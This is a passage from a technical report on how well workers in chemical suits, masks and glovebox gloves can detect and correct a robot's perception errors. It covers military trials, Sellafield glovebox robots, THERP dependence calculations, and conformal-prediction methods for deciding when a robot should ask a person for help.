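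But gloves don't explain why the Marines got worse at watching for letters and numbers, because that test used one hand-held button and speed didn't matter. Kelly and colleagues suggest that discomfort or warmth may have made the Marines less attentive. The drop in performance was not significant in the first hour, but it was over the first four hours.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's weights multiply the chance of an error in entering a fix by 1.5 when a person wears protective clothing and gloves, but leave the chance of a detection error unchanged. In the Marines' tests, errors rose by a factor of about 1.9 on the four-button task and about 1.4 on the watching task. These factors come from quick laboratory tests, so they shouldn't replace the official weights. Still, assuming no effect on detection looks too optimistic for someone in a full suit.

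### Why some trials find little harm

Other trials found much smaller effects. *Psychological Measurements During the Wear of the US Aircrew Chemical Defense Ensemble* (Hamilton and Zapata, 1983) compared 12 people who wore a protective suit for six hours with 12 who wore an ordinary flight suit. Participants could watch television, play video games or read, and took mental tests only at the beginning and end.

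On three of the four tests, the wearers' speed in giving correct answers rose by 12% to 23% relative to the other group. Their accuracy changed by between −4% and +2%. Few of the differences were statistically significant. Hamilton and Zapata suggest that a little stress stimulated the wearers. Women's mood worsened in the suit while men's improved slightly, but only women took part on the hottest days, so temperature could explain the difference.

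**Sensitivity** explains part of the contrast with the Marines. When researchers compare two separate groups of n people, the smallest difference they have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √(2/n)

standard deviations. With 12 in each group that is about 1.1, which is a large effect. The Marines' loss on the watching task was only about half a standard deviation, and two groups of 12 would reveal a loss that size only about one time in five. The Navy team could detect it because each Marine took the tests both in and out of the suit, which cancels out much of the variation between people.

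Duration and heat also matter. Hamilton and Zapata's participants did no demanding work during the six hours, and their suits were not very hot inside. If they had spent that time decoding messages at 33°C, the test at the end might well have shown a larger loss.

The task also affects what a trial can find. Kelly and colleagues describe a 1984 study by King and Frelin in which military medical staff carried out basic medical tasks in the full suit. The staff were slower on every task but made few errors, and after six days of practice they were faster but still slower than normal. People who can work at their own pace can take longer and still do the job properly, so a medical trial that counts only mistakes might miss the slowdown caused by the suit.

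Measuring accuracy only on the work people attempt can also mislead. Johnson and Silver cite a trial in which tank crews wore suits for up to 72 hours and hit 99% of the targets they engaged. But as time went on, the crews tried to engage fewer targets and took longer over each. Fine and Kobrick's map plotters also plotted fewer targets in the heat, with little loss of accuracy.

Small delays can also build up when many people depend on each other. Taylor and Orlansky report that one large mock battle lasted 82% longer under simulated chemical conditions. The attackers' losses per defender lost rose from 2.4 to 4.0.

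People in protective equipment can therefore often work accurately if they have enough time and suitable controls. They can take that time when the robot flags an error, stops and waits, but not when they have to catch a silent error before the arm completes its movement.

How people feel in protective equipment is also an unreliable guide to how well they perform. Johnson and Silver mention Canadian fighter pilots who flew effectively in full protective equipment but reported more fatigue and lower mood. A supervisor's complaints are a good reason to improve the equipment, but they don't measure how many errors the supervisor is missing.

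### What accurate cues recovered in the Stinger trial

Of these trials, Johnson and Silver's comes closest to having a machine help a person in a protective suit find something. It studied two-person teams that operate the Stinger, a shoulder-fired missile that homes in on an aircraft's heat. The chief searches for aircraft and identifies them through binoculars, and the gunner aims and fires.

The researchers tested 29 teams of trainees against scale-model aircraft at a desert range. Each team faced the same 13 situations in uniform and again in the full suit. They had to identify every aircraft by sight, treating American models as friendly and Soviet ones as hostile.

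Twelve teams searched a 90-degree sector without help. The other 17 had a screen that showed the number of aircraft, their direction and distance, and whether they were planes or helicopters, but not which were hostile. The table gives the average times for helicopters.

| Stage | No cues, uniform | No cues, suit | Cues, uniform | Cues, suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance to detection | 7.0 s | 8.5 s | 7.6 s | 7.7 s |
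| Detection to identification | 9.0 s | 10.9 s | 9.5 s | 10.9 s |
| Identification to firing | 6.4 s | 10.7 s | 5.4 s | 7.4 s |
| Total | 22.4 s | 30.1 s | 22.5 s | 26.0 s |

Without cues, the suit added 7.7 seconds. Suited teams with cues were 4.1 seconds faster than suited teams without them, which is 53% of the added time, the share Johnson and Silver say the cues restored.

The calculation compares different teams, so the cued teams might simply have been better. Comparing each group's times with and without the suit gives a similar result, because the suit slowed the cued teams by 3.5 seconds and the uncued teams by 7.7. But times varied widely between teams. For the period from detection to firing, neither the overall effect of the cues nor their effect on the delay caused by the suit was statistically significant. The 53% is therefore a rough estimate and could be far from the true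 figure.

The results for hostile helicopters shot down are stronger evidence. Without cues, the teams' success rate fell from 83% in uniform to 63% in the suit. With cues it barely changed, from 68% to 70%, and this difference between the groups was statistically significant.

The cues did not speed up identification, which took suited teams 10.9 seconds with or without them. Most of the time they saved came later, while the gunner was aiming. The results for planes were similar. On average, suited teams with cues completed five of six steps earlier in the plane's flight than uniformed teams without cues, but they identified the approaching plane later, when it was 1.1 km away rather than 1.45 km. A coloured box on a display might likewise help a masked worker find a suspicious object, but the worker would still have to decide what it was.

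Teams with cues correctly identified 75% of the hostile helicopters they detected, compared with 90% for teams without cues. The suit made almost no difference to either figure, and Johnson and Silver could not explain the gap. The suit did seem to affect the identification of friendly planes, which fell from 58% correct in uniform to 40% in the suit. Johnson and Silver used a lenient test of significance for both comparisons, so either difference could be due to chance. If the drop for friendly planes is real, it resembles an increase in wrong corrections, because a team that misidentifies a friendly plane might then fire at it.

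Johnson and Silver blame mainly the mask and Kelly and colleagues mainly the gloves, probably because the tasks differed. The mask kept the chief's eyes too far from the binoculars and stopped gunners from seeing some of the aiming marks in their sights, and neither problem arises at a keyboard.

### If the cue had been wrong

Every cue in the trial was accurate, and every alert was followed by at least one aircraft. The trial therefore didn't test what happens when a cue points to the wrong place, indicates something that isn't there, or is missing.

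A simple calculation shows how accurate the cues would need to be. Suppose that a correct cue saves a suited team 4.1 seconds, a wrong one costs L seconds, and a share q of cues are correct. The average saving is then

4.1q − L(1 − q)

If a wrong cue wastes 10 seconds, cues save time overall only if more than about 71% of them are correct. If it wastes 30 seconds, the threshold rises to about 88%. These delays are invented, but a mask with a narrow field of view would probably lengthen them, because the wearer sees less of the area around the place the cue points to.

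The calculation also leaves out errors that people miss altogether. In Kunar's mammogram experiments, students who saw a misplaced box straight away missed more cancers than those who searched the image first. But searching first takes time, which a worker already slowed by a mask and gloves may struggle to spare.

If a display marks most of a robot's errors but not all, someone in a mask might search less widely than usual for the rest. The Stinger trial can't show whether this happens. The teams with cues knew how many aircraft to look for, whereas a person checking a robot wouldn't know how many unmarked errors there were. Teams in the trial also eventually detected over 98% of all the aircraft.

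### Workarounds and practice

The Stinger teams worked around their protective equipment. Some chiefs closed one eye, turned the binoculars sideways to look through one side, or stopped using them. Some gunners shifted their masks to see the aiming marks, which broke the seal but was safe because there was no gas. A worker who lifts a visor in a contaminated room to check a robot's work may catch the error but be exposed to the hazard.

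Thinner gloves involve a similar compromise. Taylor and Orlansky report that gloves 7 or 14 thousandths of an inch thick allow better touch and finger control than the standard 22-thousandths gloves, but seem more likely to fail. The medical staff in King and Frelin's study also worked better in a more sensitive prototype glove, but it tended to develop flaws.

Practice is safer, and it probably helps when heat isn't a serious problem. All the gunners in the Stinger trial had trouble plugging in a cable with gloves at first, but they learned to do it after repeated attempts. However, Taylor and Orlansky point out that the field studies meant to measure the benefit of training did not first establish stable performance in uniform, so some of the improvement could have come from learning the task itself rather than from learning to do it in protective equipment.

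Spending more time in the suit may not help. Marines who remembered wearing one for more hours before the experiment slowed down more on the simple response test. Their recollections may have been inaccurate, and Kelly and colleagues have no explanation for the result. Until there is better evidence, it seems wiser to have workers practise the correction itself in full equipment, including finding and pressing the right button, than to rely on how long they have worn it.

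## Nuclear gloveboxes: sorting waste through thick gloves or by robot

The gloves of a nuclear glovebox are built into its wall, unlike those in the military trials, which moved with the wearer. Workers put both arms into the box to handle what is inside, and have to pull them out to touch anything else, including an ordinary screen or stop button.

Nuclear sites are beginning to replace workers' gloved hands with robot arms. Published accounts of these projects don't include data on how often people catch a robot's perception errors. The available numbers come from methods for estimating human error, which safety analysts developed mainly for control rooms and maintenance work.

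### Sorting waste by hand

Sellafield, a large nuclear site in north-west England, has more than 700 gloveboxes, according to Sellafield Ltd's *Nuclear gloveboxes*. A typical one has a steel frame, panels of metal or Perspex, long PVC gloves and a port for passing things in. Workers may also wear lead-lined, heat-resistant or cut-resistant gloves. Some boxes are up to 60 years old and still contain contaminated pipework, cables, valves and sharp objects that aren't always visible.

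Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin describe a common job in which workers open a sealed canister, empty it into the glovebox and sort the items by radioactivity and other hazards. They may have to cut an item up or bag it before repacking it. Because nobody knows what the canister holds, they can't fully define the task in advance, which also makes errors harder to recognise. For example, a worker who is still finding out where a rag belongs may not be able to tell that it is in the wrong bag.

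Piercing a glove can be much worse than putting a blade in the wrong bag. *Robot Assisted Glovebox Teleoperation for Nuclear Industry* reports that punctured gloves have led to "lifetime doses" of radiation. A robot keeps hands out of the box, but a robot arm working through a glove port usually has a protective sleeve, which a blade can also cut. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin warn that such a cut could expose the arm's internal parts to radiation or even breach the box's containment.

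Old gloveboxes eventually become waste. In September 2024, Sellafield workers in air-fed suits and respirators disconnected one, cut it up, then sorted and packaged the pieces. They probably had some of the same trouble seeing and using their hands as the soldiers in chemical suits, but their equipment was different enough that the Army's figures don't directly apply.

### Robots on trial at Sellafield and elsewhere

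The most advanced project for existing gloveboxes, RrOBO (Risk Reduction of Glovebox Operations), puts a remotely controlled, sleeved robot arm through one of the box's ports. Sellafield Ltd's *RrOBO* describes its use in two radioactive gloveboxes, where engineers operated the arm while glovebox operators gave support and feedback. The arm can move materials, take swabs, clean surfaces and scan for radiation. The person controlling the arm identifies each object, so there are no labels from a machine to correct.

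A prototype from the Robotics and AI Collaboration (RAICo), a UK nuclear research partnership, adds software that detects sharp objects and creates virtual no-go zones around them that the robot arm can't enter. According to the UK Atomic Energy Authority, the team trained the detector on pictures of scissors, knives and sharp industrial objects, including images from gloveboxes in different lighting. The zones were harder to place in Sellafield's system because its camera sits outside the box and has no fixed position relative to the arm.

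UKAEA gives no figures for the detector's accuracy. If the detector misses a blade, no zone appears and the screen looks normal, so the operator has to notice the blade without any warning. They may also be less careful around it because they expect the software to keep the arm away.

Other projects automate more of the work or move the person further from it. Sellafield Ltd's *Sellafield pioneers safer, smarter ‘flat pack’ approach* (2026) describes how robots and a laser cut up a contaminated glovebox remotely, a job workers used to do by hand in protective equipment. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Sellafield plutonium gloveboxes pass the test* describes 50 automated gloveboxes that will process more than 30,000 packages of plutonium, which is more uniform work than sorting mixed waste.

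At Oldbury, a former power station, workers in full protective gear reach over thick walls with gripping tools to retrieve debris from fuel elements. Tomorrow's World Today's *Robots Will be Deployed to Help Clean Decommissioned Nuclear Plants* reports trials there of remote arms that let the operator feel resistance when the robot grips something. It also describes Auto-SAS, a £9.5 million project to identify, categorise and sort mixed waste automatically. Of these systems, Auto-SAS is most like the robot in the invented glovebox scene.

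*Dual-Arm Telerobotic Platform for Robotic Hotbox Operations for Nuclear Waste Disposition* (Lee and Park, 2024), from the United States, describes a two-armed robot. Its operator wears a virtual-reality headset and gloves that let the operator feel what the robot touches.

| System | Where the person is | What the person does | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary glovebox | At the box, arms in its gloves | Everything | Routine use |
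| RrOBO | At remote controls | Identifies items and steers the arm | Proven in two radioactive gloveboxes |
| Sharp-object detector | At remote controls | Steers, while software blocks some movements | Prototype, shown in a mock-up in 2025 |
| Remote laser cutting | Away from the glovebox | Works through robots | One glovebox finished, a second under way in May |
| Automated plutonium gloveboxes | Mostly at remote monitors | Supervises | Tests complete, operation due in 2029 |
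| Oldbury arms | At remote controls | Steers and feels the grip | On trial |
| Auto-SAS | Not yet clear | Software is meant to do the sorting | Tests due from about mid-2027 |
| US two-armed robot | At a remote station | Steers both arms | Tested without radiation by 2024 |

An operator who steers a robot from a seat avoids most of the problems of thick gloves, which nearly doubled wrong button presses in the Marines' tests. But Alharthi, Tokatli and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Manipulation Operator Intention Detection from Force Data* that guiding an arm through every movement takes so much concentration that operators tire and make more mistakes, although the paper doesn't measure the increase.

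The proposed remedy is software that works out what the operator is trying to do, so that the robot can finish the job. It uses the positions, speeds and forces of the arm's joints instead of a camera, so a dirty window doesn't affect it. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 89% for identifying the task in progress and 86% for forecasting it over a five-second window. If the robot acts on a wrong forecast, the operator has to catch a new kind of error.

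Some designs put the robot and a worker's gloved hands in the same box. To help software locate the hands, Sharma, Huang and colleagues (2024) filmed ten people working in a glovebox while a robot passed them blocks and tools (*The Collection of a Human Robot Collaboration Dataset for Cooperative Assembly*). Shiny metal surfaces make hands harder to find, and software trained on earlier image collections did not work well on these videos. Half the videos show bare hands, so that software can still find a hand if a glove tears. The software's mistakes could put the worker at risk, because someone with both arms through the wall of the box can't easily step back from a moving robot.

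### The argument for 0.25%

Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin think that designers put too much effort into making robots right first time and too little into recovery. People make mistakes too, they point out, but often put them right. If 5% of attempts fail, and 5% of attempts to recover also fail, the share of cases that end in failure is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

That is a 20-fold improvement without any change to the robot's accuracy. The calculation allows only one attempt at recovery, but real work often allows several. The paper links this to the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and harm occurs only when the holes line up. In that model, the simplest way to reduce harm is to add safeguards.

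A robot is safer when somebody can correct it, but the figure of 0.25% is much less certain. Its 5% error rate comes from an informal rule that people get 95% of tasks right, which Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin trace to tests such as image recognition. They offer it as a simplified example, not as a measurement of glovebox work.

The 5% allowance for failed recoveries also has to cover every step of a correction, including noticing the error, identifying the object and entering a fix. The NRC method described earlier gives a 5% chance of missing something that a person must search for without an alarm. When an error triggers no alarm, the chance of missing it therefore uses the whole allowance, leaving none for failures in the later steps.

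The calculation leaves out correct labels that the operator wrongly changes. Of 10,000 items, the robot would label 9,500 correctly. If the operator wrongly changed 1% of those, that would add 95 errors to the predicted 25.

### What happens when the failures are linked

Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the operator is no more likely to fail on items the robot gets wrong than on others. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, considered almost the same calculation for one person checking another's work. If both people have the same error rate and their errors are independent, the chance that one makes an error and the other misses it is the square of that rate. Swain and Guttmann called this situation "most unusual".

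Their handbook sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which has five levels of dependence between one failure and the next. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that a single formula covers all five:

chance that recovery fails = a + (1 − a)k

Here *k* is the basic failure rate, and *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. In simple terms, the operator cannot correct a fraction *a* of the errors and fails at rate *k* on the rest. The table applies the formula to Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin's example.

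| Dependence | Value of a | Recoveries that fail | Overall failure | Wrong items left in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5% | 0.25% | 25 |
| Low | 1/20 | 9.75% | 0.49% | 49 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 18.6% | 0.93% | 93 |
| High | 1/2 | 52.5% | 2.6% | 263 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 5% | 500 |

Swain and Guttmann's own table gives the same recovery figures, rounded. The final error rate can therefore range from 0.25% to 5%, even though the basic error rates of the robot and the operator do not change.

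Dependence between checks also weakens the case for adding more of them. If the checks are independent, a second person would reduce the 25 remaining errors to about one. If each check depends highly on the one before, a second person would only reduce 263 errors to about 138. Dependence also limited the benefit of having students vote on blood cells, because they tended to be wrong about the same cells.

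The handbook has no strict rule for choosing a level of dependence, but its guidance is sensible. Dependence tends to be stronger when two tasks are closely related and close together in place and time, and when the people doing them have similar training and status. An analyst who is unsure between two levels should choose the higher one.

The handbook gives the example of a man checking his own tax return. If he wrote a 3 that looks like an 8 and misread it when adding up, he will probably misread it again. Waiting a day would help him forget the sums, but if he misunderstood an ambiguous instruction, he would probably misunderstand it the same way the next day.

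Dependence between the operator and the software seems moderate or high when both judge the same object at the same moment from the same camera picture. The overall failure probability would then be 0.9% to 2.6%, roughly four to ten times the original estimate. The choice of dependence level is a judgement, as in any THERP analysis.

### How one clouded window misleads both camera and person

A clouded window limits what both cameras and people can see. If haze hides a blade's edge and dulls its glint, the software may label the blade as cloth. An operator looking through the same haze sees a dull grey shape, and may also see the word "cloth" on a nearby screen. According to Swain and Guttmann, what people expect to see can link one error to another.

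Some invented numbers show how strong this link could be. Suppose that one item in ten lies behind a clouded patch, where the software and the operator each misidentify 41% of items. Elsewhere, each misidentifies 1%. Both then have an overall error rate of 5%, as in the original argument:

0.1 × 41% + 0.9 × 1% = 5%

But the chance that both are wrong about the same item is

0.1 × 0.41² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.0169, or about 1.7%.

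That is nearly seven times 0.25%, even though neither the software nor the operator influences the other. Almost all the shared failures come from the clouded patch. Testing the two separately would show a 5% failure rate for each, but not that they tend to fail together.

More cameras would not necessarily prevent shared failures, because they might look through the same haze. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin say that operators have to manage poor visibility as they work, such as by looking from another angle through a clear part of the window. In the example, if this second view reduced the operator's error rate behind the clouded patch from 41% to 5%, shared failures would fall to about 0.2%.

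Working remotely doesn't guarantee a good view. The University of Birmingham describes an operator who watches a robot through lead glass 1.6 metres thick, has little sense of depth, and moves each joint with a separate switch. Radiation can also gradually damage robots, so a system that passed its tests when new may need testing again.

An operator can feel some errors instead of seeing them. In Lee and Park's trial, the robot failed to put a bottle through a port because it was holding the bottle at an unworkable angle. The operator changed the grip with the other hand and then succeeded. A mislabelled blade is harder to notice than a jammed bottle because it can go into a soft bag without resistance.

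Alarms could draw attention to some of the errors that operators can't feel, but the false alarms that Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin warn about could undo much of the benefit. Suppose 10 items in 1,000 are sharp, and a detector finds nine of them but also raises an alarm for 5% of the items that aren't sharp. The operator would receive about 59 alarms, and about 50 would be false. If the operator came to ignore half of all alarms and dealt correctly with 95% of the rest, they would fail to correct 52.5% of the errors that triggered an alarm, the same share as at high dependence.

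### Adjusting the odds for fatigue, time and working conditions

The 5% figures also assume ordinary conditions. Human reliability analysis, the field that THERP belongs to, adjusts such figures for the circumstances in which people work. The NRC's current method, IDHEAS-ECA, uses 20 factors in four groups, which the NRC lists in an earlier version of its report:

- The surroundings, including visibility, noise, heat and anything that restricts movement.
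- The equipment, including how clearly it shows what it is doing.
- The staff, including training, procedures and teamwork.
- The task, including familiarity, interruptions, mental fatigue, time pressure and physical demands.

For example, an operator might search for silent errors in poor lighting after more than 30 minutes of demanding, continuous attention. The base failure rate is 5%, and the method's weights are 2 for the poor lighting and 2.5 for the prolonged attention.

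The result depends on how the weights combine. If each adds its own extra risk, the total weight is 1 + 1 + 1.5 = 3.5, and the operator misses 17.5% of errors. If they multiply, the total weight is 5, and the operator misses 25%. The NRC has funded the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for the form of the NRC's calculation, and the lab's report includes an exploratory analysis of how to work out the factors' effects.

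Time pressure, as one of the 20 factors, covers only the effect of feeling rushed, and the risk of running out of time comes on top. If the operator misses 17.5% of errors and there is also a 10% chance that the arm will drop the item before anyone can react, the overall chance of failure is

1 − (1 − 0.175)(1 − 0.1) = 0.26, or 26%.

SPAR-H, an older method for which the NRC has published step-by-step guidance, accounts for dependence after these adjustments. The table follows the same order but leaves out the time limit. It uses THERP's formula for high dependence and assumes that the robot still gets 5% of items wrong.

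| Operator's basic failure rate | Overall failure, zero dependence | Overall failure, high dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, good conditions | 0.25% | 2.6% |
| 17.5%, poor lighting and long attention | 0.9% | 2.9% |

When the failures are independent, poor conditions make the result three and a half times worse. At high dependence, they make it only about 12% worse, because the operator was already failing to correct most of the robot's errors. On these numbers, rest alone would do little for an operator who can't see the blade. Better lighting could help more than the table suggests, because it might also reduce the dependence by giving both the camera and the operator a clearer view.

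THERP also accounts for the vigilance decrement. For control room staff watching displays without alarms, Swain and Guttmann modelled the decline in detection over time as an exponential curve because it fitted reasonably well and was convenient.

The NRC's more recent model of dependence, from 2021, is based on how the first failure changes the situation for whoever acts next and which kinds of mistake it makes more likely. This may suit robot sorting better than a fixed percentage, because by the time the operator looks, the arm may already have buried the blade under other waste, leaving less to see and less time to act.

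### How much evidence lies behind the numbers

Swain and Guttmann set THERP's percentages for dependence by judgement, choosing values that gave believable results and calling them interim. They rejected an earlier scale, in which low dependence meant about 25%, because the jump from zero was too large. On that scale, low dependence would have made the overall chance of failure in the glovebox example 1.4% instead of 0.49%. Yang and Park found no documented technical basis for THERP's values, which analysts have used unchanged for more than 40 years.

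Yang and Park have begun to test THERP's dependence levels with data from students who operated a simulated nuclear plant. For pairs of actions, they calculated how much more often people failed the later one if they had failed the earlier one. Dependence ranged from about 20% to 100% in the eight pairs they tabulate, well above THERP's 5% for low dependence.

These estimates are very rough. Each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, and one of the two 100% results comes from a single student who failed both actions. Every pair in the table includes at least one double failure, so the table can't show how often dependence was absent. Yang and Park used students because professional operators rarely made errors on the simulator.

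They also found that dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions involved different areas of the display, which fits the idea that a separate view helps. But the six factors they tested explained only about a third of the variation between pairs, and they describe the analysis as preliminary.

Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin also cite a 2014 experiment by Jang and colleagues on how often people fail to recover from errors when using on-screen controls in digital nuclear control rooms. They cite it as evidence that recovery depends on the task and the type of error, and add that recovery can succeed as often as the original attempt. A figure of 5% is therefore possible for some tasks, but the variation is a reason not to apply one figure to all of them. The experiment studied human errors, so it doesn't show how well people recover from a machine's mistakes.

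None of this evidence covers AI perception. THERP describes links between human actions, and in one worked example Swain and Guttmann assume that equipment failures and human failures are completely independent. That assumption is reasonable for a valve that might stick and a worker who might forget to open it, but poor for a camera and a person looking through the same window. The formula can still show the effect of a link between their errors, but its percentages don't measure how strong that link is.

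A mock-up glovebox could provide that missing number. Researchers would plant items of known type, let the software label them, and ask operators to correct its mistakes. They would also need to measure k, the operators' usual failure rate, on a representative mix of items. If the software mislabels w items and the operators fail to correct m of those, Yang and Park's method gives

a = (m/w − k) / (1 − k).

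For example, if operators usually fail on 5% of items but leave 14 of the software's 40 mistakes uncorrected, a is about 0.32, between moderate and high dependence. The estimate would be uncertain with only 40 mistakes, but it would be based on measurements with the actual window, camera and operators.

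## Designs meant to make correction more dependable

A mock-up glovebox would let researchers measure how often operators fail to correct a robot, but the measurement is useful only if somebody can then reduce those failures. Engineers can change when the robot asks for help, how people answer it and what it does if nobody answers. Employers can test supervisors with planted errors and limit how long they watch. The evidence for these designs comes from laboratories, airports and simulations. None of it involved heavy gloves or masks, and the researchers did not deliberately tire anyone.

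### Asking below a confidence threshold

A robot that asks for help takes over the job of detecting errors from the person, so designers mainly have to decide when it should ask. The simplest rule is a confidence threshold, as in the NIST bin-picking system. For example, a robot might act when its top label scores at least 0.8 and ask when the score is lower. The threshold is easier to set if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the labels scored at 0.8 are right, and likewise for other scores.

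The table shows how the threshold affects missed errors and calls for help, using invented numbers for a robot that makes 100 errors in 10,000 picks. In this example, the person fixes 98% of the errors they know about, notices half of the errors the robot doesn't ask about, and spoils 1% of the correct picks it does ask about.

| Robot asks below | Errors flagged | Needless calls | Share of calls about a real error | Errors left |
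|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 50 | 44% | 32 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 400 | 15% | 21 |
| 0.95 | 90 | 2,000 | 4% | 27 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 11 errors but adds 380 calls. Raising it to 0.95 adds another 1,620 calls and leaves more errors than at 0.8, because the person now changes about 20 correct picks to wrong ones. Only 7 of the 27 errors at 0.95 are the robot's own, so if those involve blades and the other 20 are rags put in the sharps bin, the highest threshold is still the safest.

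The table also assumes that people treat 2,000 needless calls as carefully as 50, which is doubtful. According to Huegli's *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance* (2021), how much operators comply with alarms depends on what share of them are genuine. At a threshold of 0.95, only about one in 23 is genuine.

### How conformal prediction sets the threshold

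Conformal prediction sets the threshold from data. Suppose engineers take 99 items from the glovebox, identify each by hand, and record the score the software gave the correct label. If the tenth-lowest score is 0.12, the robot lists every label that scores at least 0.12 for each new item. If the list has exactly one label, the robot acts on it, and otherwise it asks a person.

That list will include a new item's true label at least 90% of the time, because the label's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking and the list omits the label only if its score falls in one of the lowest ten. For N calibration items and a tolerated failure rate ε, the cut-off is the kth lowest calibration score, where k is (N + 1)ε rounded down. The guarantee holds however poor the scores are, since poor scores only produce longer lists and more questions.

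If the software scores a new item at 0.80 for cloth and 0.15 for blade, both labels pass the cut-off and the robot asks a person. If the scores are 0.95 and 0.03, only cloth passes and the robot continues without asking.

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied the method to robots that plan with a large language model. In their system, KnowNo, the model proposes four possible next steps, the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and the model scores all five. If more than one option passes the cut-off, the robot shows those options to a person, who picks one or halts the robot if none is right.

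In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person, with only partial information about that person's preferences. The team made the task ambiguous on purpose and set a target of 75% success. In 50 trials, the robot completed 74% of tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it needed a person's answer at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler rule with the same planning success asked at 72% of steps and in every trial, so the conformal method reduced the requests.

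### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the average across tasks. With KnowNo, if new tasks come from the same mix as the calibration tasks, the robot and its human helper will complete at least the chosen share of them. The calibration sample could be unrepresentative by chance, so Ren and colleagues set the cut-off strictly enough for the guarantee to hold for 99% of the samples they might have drawn.

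KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the planner receives a correct written description of the scene. If the detector reports a blade as cloth, the planner can choose the bag for soft waste with complete confidence. The guarantee also assumes that the robot can carry out the chosen step. In a kitchen test, a robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks.

The guarantee also depends on the person answering correctly. If the target is 90%, the robot asks for help in 60% of cases, and a tired operator answers 5% of those wrongly, the guaranteed share falls by up to 3 percentage points, to 87%.

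Rare objects are a harder problem because an average can completely hide errors on them. If one item in 100 is sharp, software that left "blade" off the list every time could still meet a 90% target by covering 91% of everything else. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) found a similar problem when they tested the method on photographs of seven skin conditions. The lists met their overall target but included harmless moles too often and melanoma, a dangerous cancer, too rarely.

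One remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each kind of object, but each kind then needs its own calibration examples. To guarantee that "blade" is on the list for 99% of blades, engineers need at least 99 blades for calibration, because the formula gives no usable cut-off with fewer. If blades make up 1% of the waste, finding 99 means identifying about 9,900 items by hand. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) tries to avoid this by using the description of a class that has no calibration data to estimate its cut-off, based on the pattern among better-documented classes. That seems worth trying in a glovebox, although an estimated cut-off gives weaker assurance than one calibrated on 99 blades.

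The 90% guarantee is an average over all items, so a robot can be right less often than that when it doesn't ask. Mehrtens and colleagues give an example with only two possible labels. A system could meet the 90% target by listing both labels for 90% of items and a single wrong label for the other 10%. It would then ask about nine items in ten and be wrong every time it acted alone. Real systems behave much better than this, and in the skin test the single-label lists were right more often than the average, but that came from the quality of the scores, not the guarantee. To assess silent errors, engineers have to measure separately how often the robot is wrong when it doesn't ask.

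### Night, fog and new waste

The guarantee also fails under new conditions, because the calibration cases no longer resemble the new ones. Mehrtens and colleagues found that lists calibrated on tissue images from some clinics missed their target on images from others, until they recalibrated with 1,000 images from the new clinics. A change in the mix of items can have the same effect, so a site that calibrates its robot on canisters of rags should recalibrate if it then opens one full of tools.

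Object detectors need a further cut-off, for whether to report an object at all, since a missed object has no label to put on a list. Here engineers set a budget for the share of objects missed. If they have n calibration images, on which the detector misses an average share R of the objects, they choose the highest cut-off for which

nR/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ budget.

With 100 images and a budget of 20%, the detector may miss at most 19.2% in calibration.

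Taylor, Picón and Dhakal tested such cut-offs on road scenes in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). A cut-off calibrated on clear days to miss at most 20% of objects missed 28% to 36% at night. Recalibrating for night brought misses back within that limit, but the detector then reported between 43 and 117 false objects per image, more than any supervisor could check. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) gives a smaller example of the same weakness. Its guarantee limits only misses, so it counts no penalty when its detector reports the moon as a kite.

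Taylor and colleagues propose letting the user set the price instead. Let λ be the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss, and p the calibrated probability that a reported object is real. Discarding the report costs λp on average and keeping it costs 1 − p, so the software should keep it whenever

p ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the software should report anything with at least a 1% chance of being real. Using this formula requires someone to state how many false alarms are acceptable, though it doesn't make them easier to handle for the person who has to answer them.

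### Asking for the right kind of help

More recent systems try to save people's time by varying the kind of help they request. In Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy's *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), the robot predicts the outcomes of several possible movements, and a vision-language model selects those that fit the instruction. If several fit, the robot asks a question in words. If none does, it asks the person to take over the arm. When the task was placing a cup in a bin, people had to act in 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when they watched and stepped in as they saw fit. The comparison favors the new method by counting a spoken question as one step, but it favors the other method by leaving out the time people spent watching.

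The simulated tests in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) are closer to correcting perception, because the robot asks which object in a picture the person means. For any given number of questions, conformal methods picked the right object more often than rival methods, including KnowNo. A program answered the questions, so the tests don't show how well people would answer them.

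A robot can also learn when help is likely to be useful. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people supervise a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor site. Each person did three ten-minute sessions. One had no alerts, one had alerts triggered by fixed rules (for example, when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds), and one had alerts from a model trained on earlier missions. The table gives the averages.

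| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 52 | 44 | 39 |

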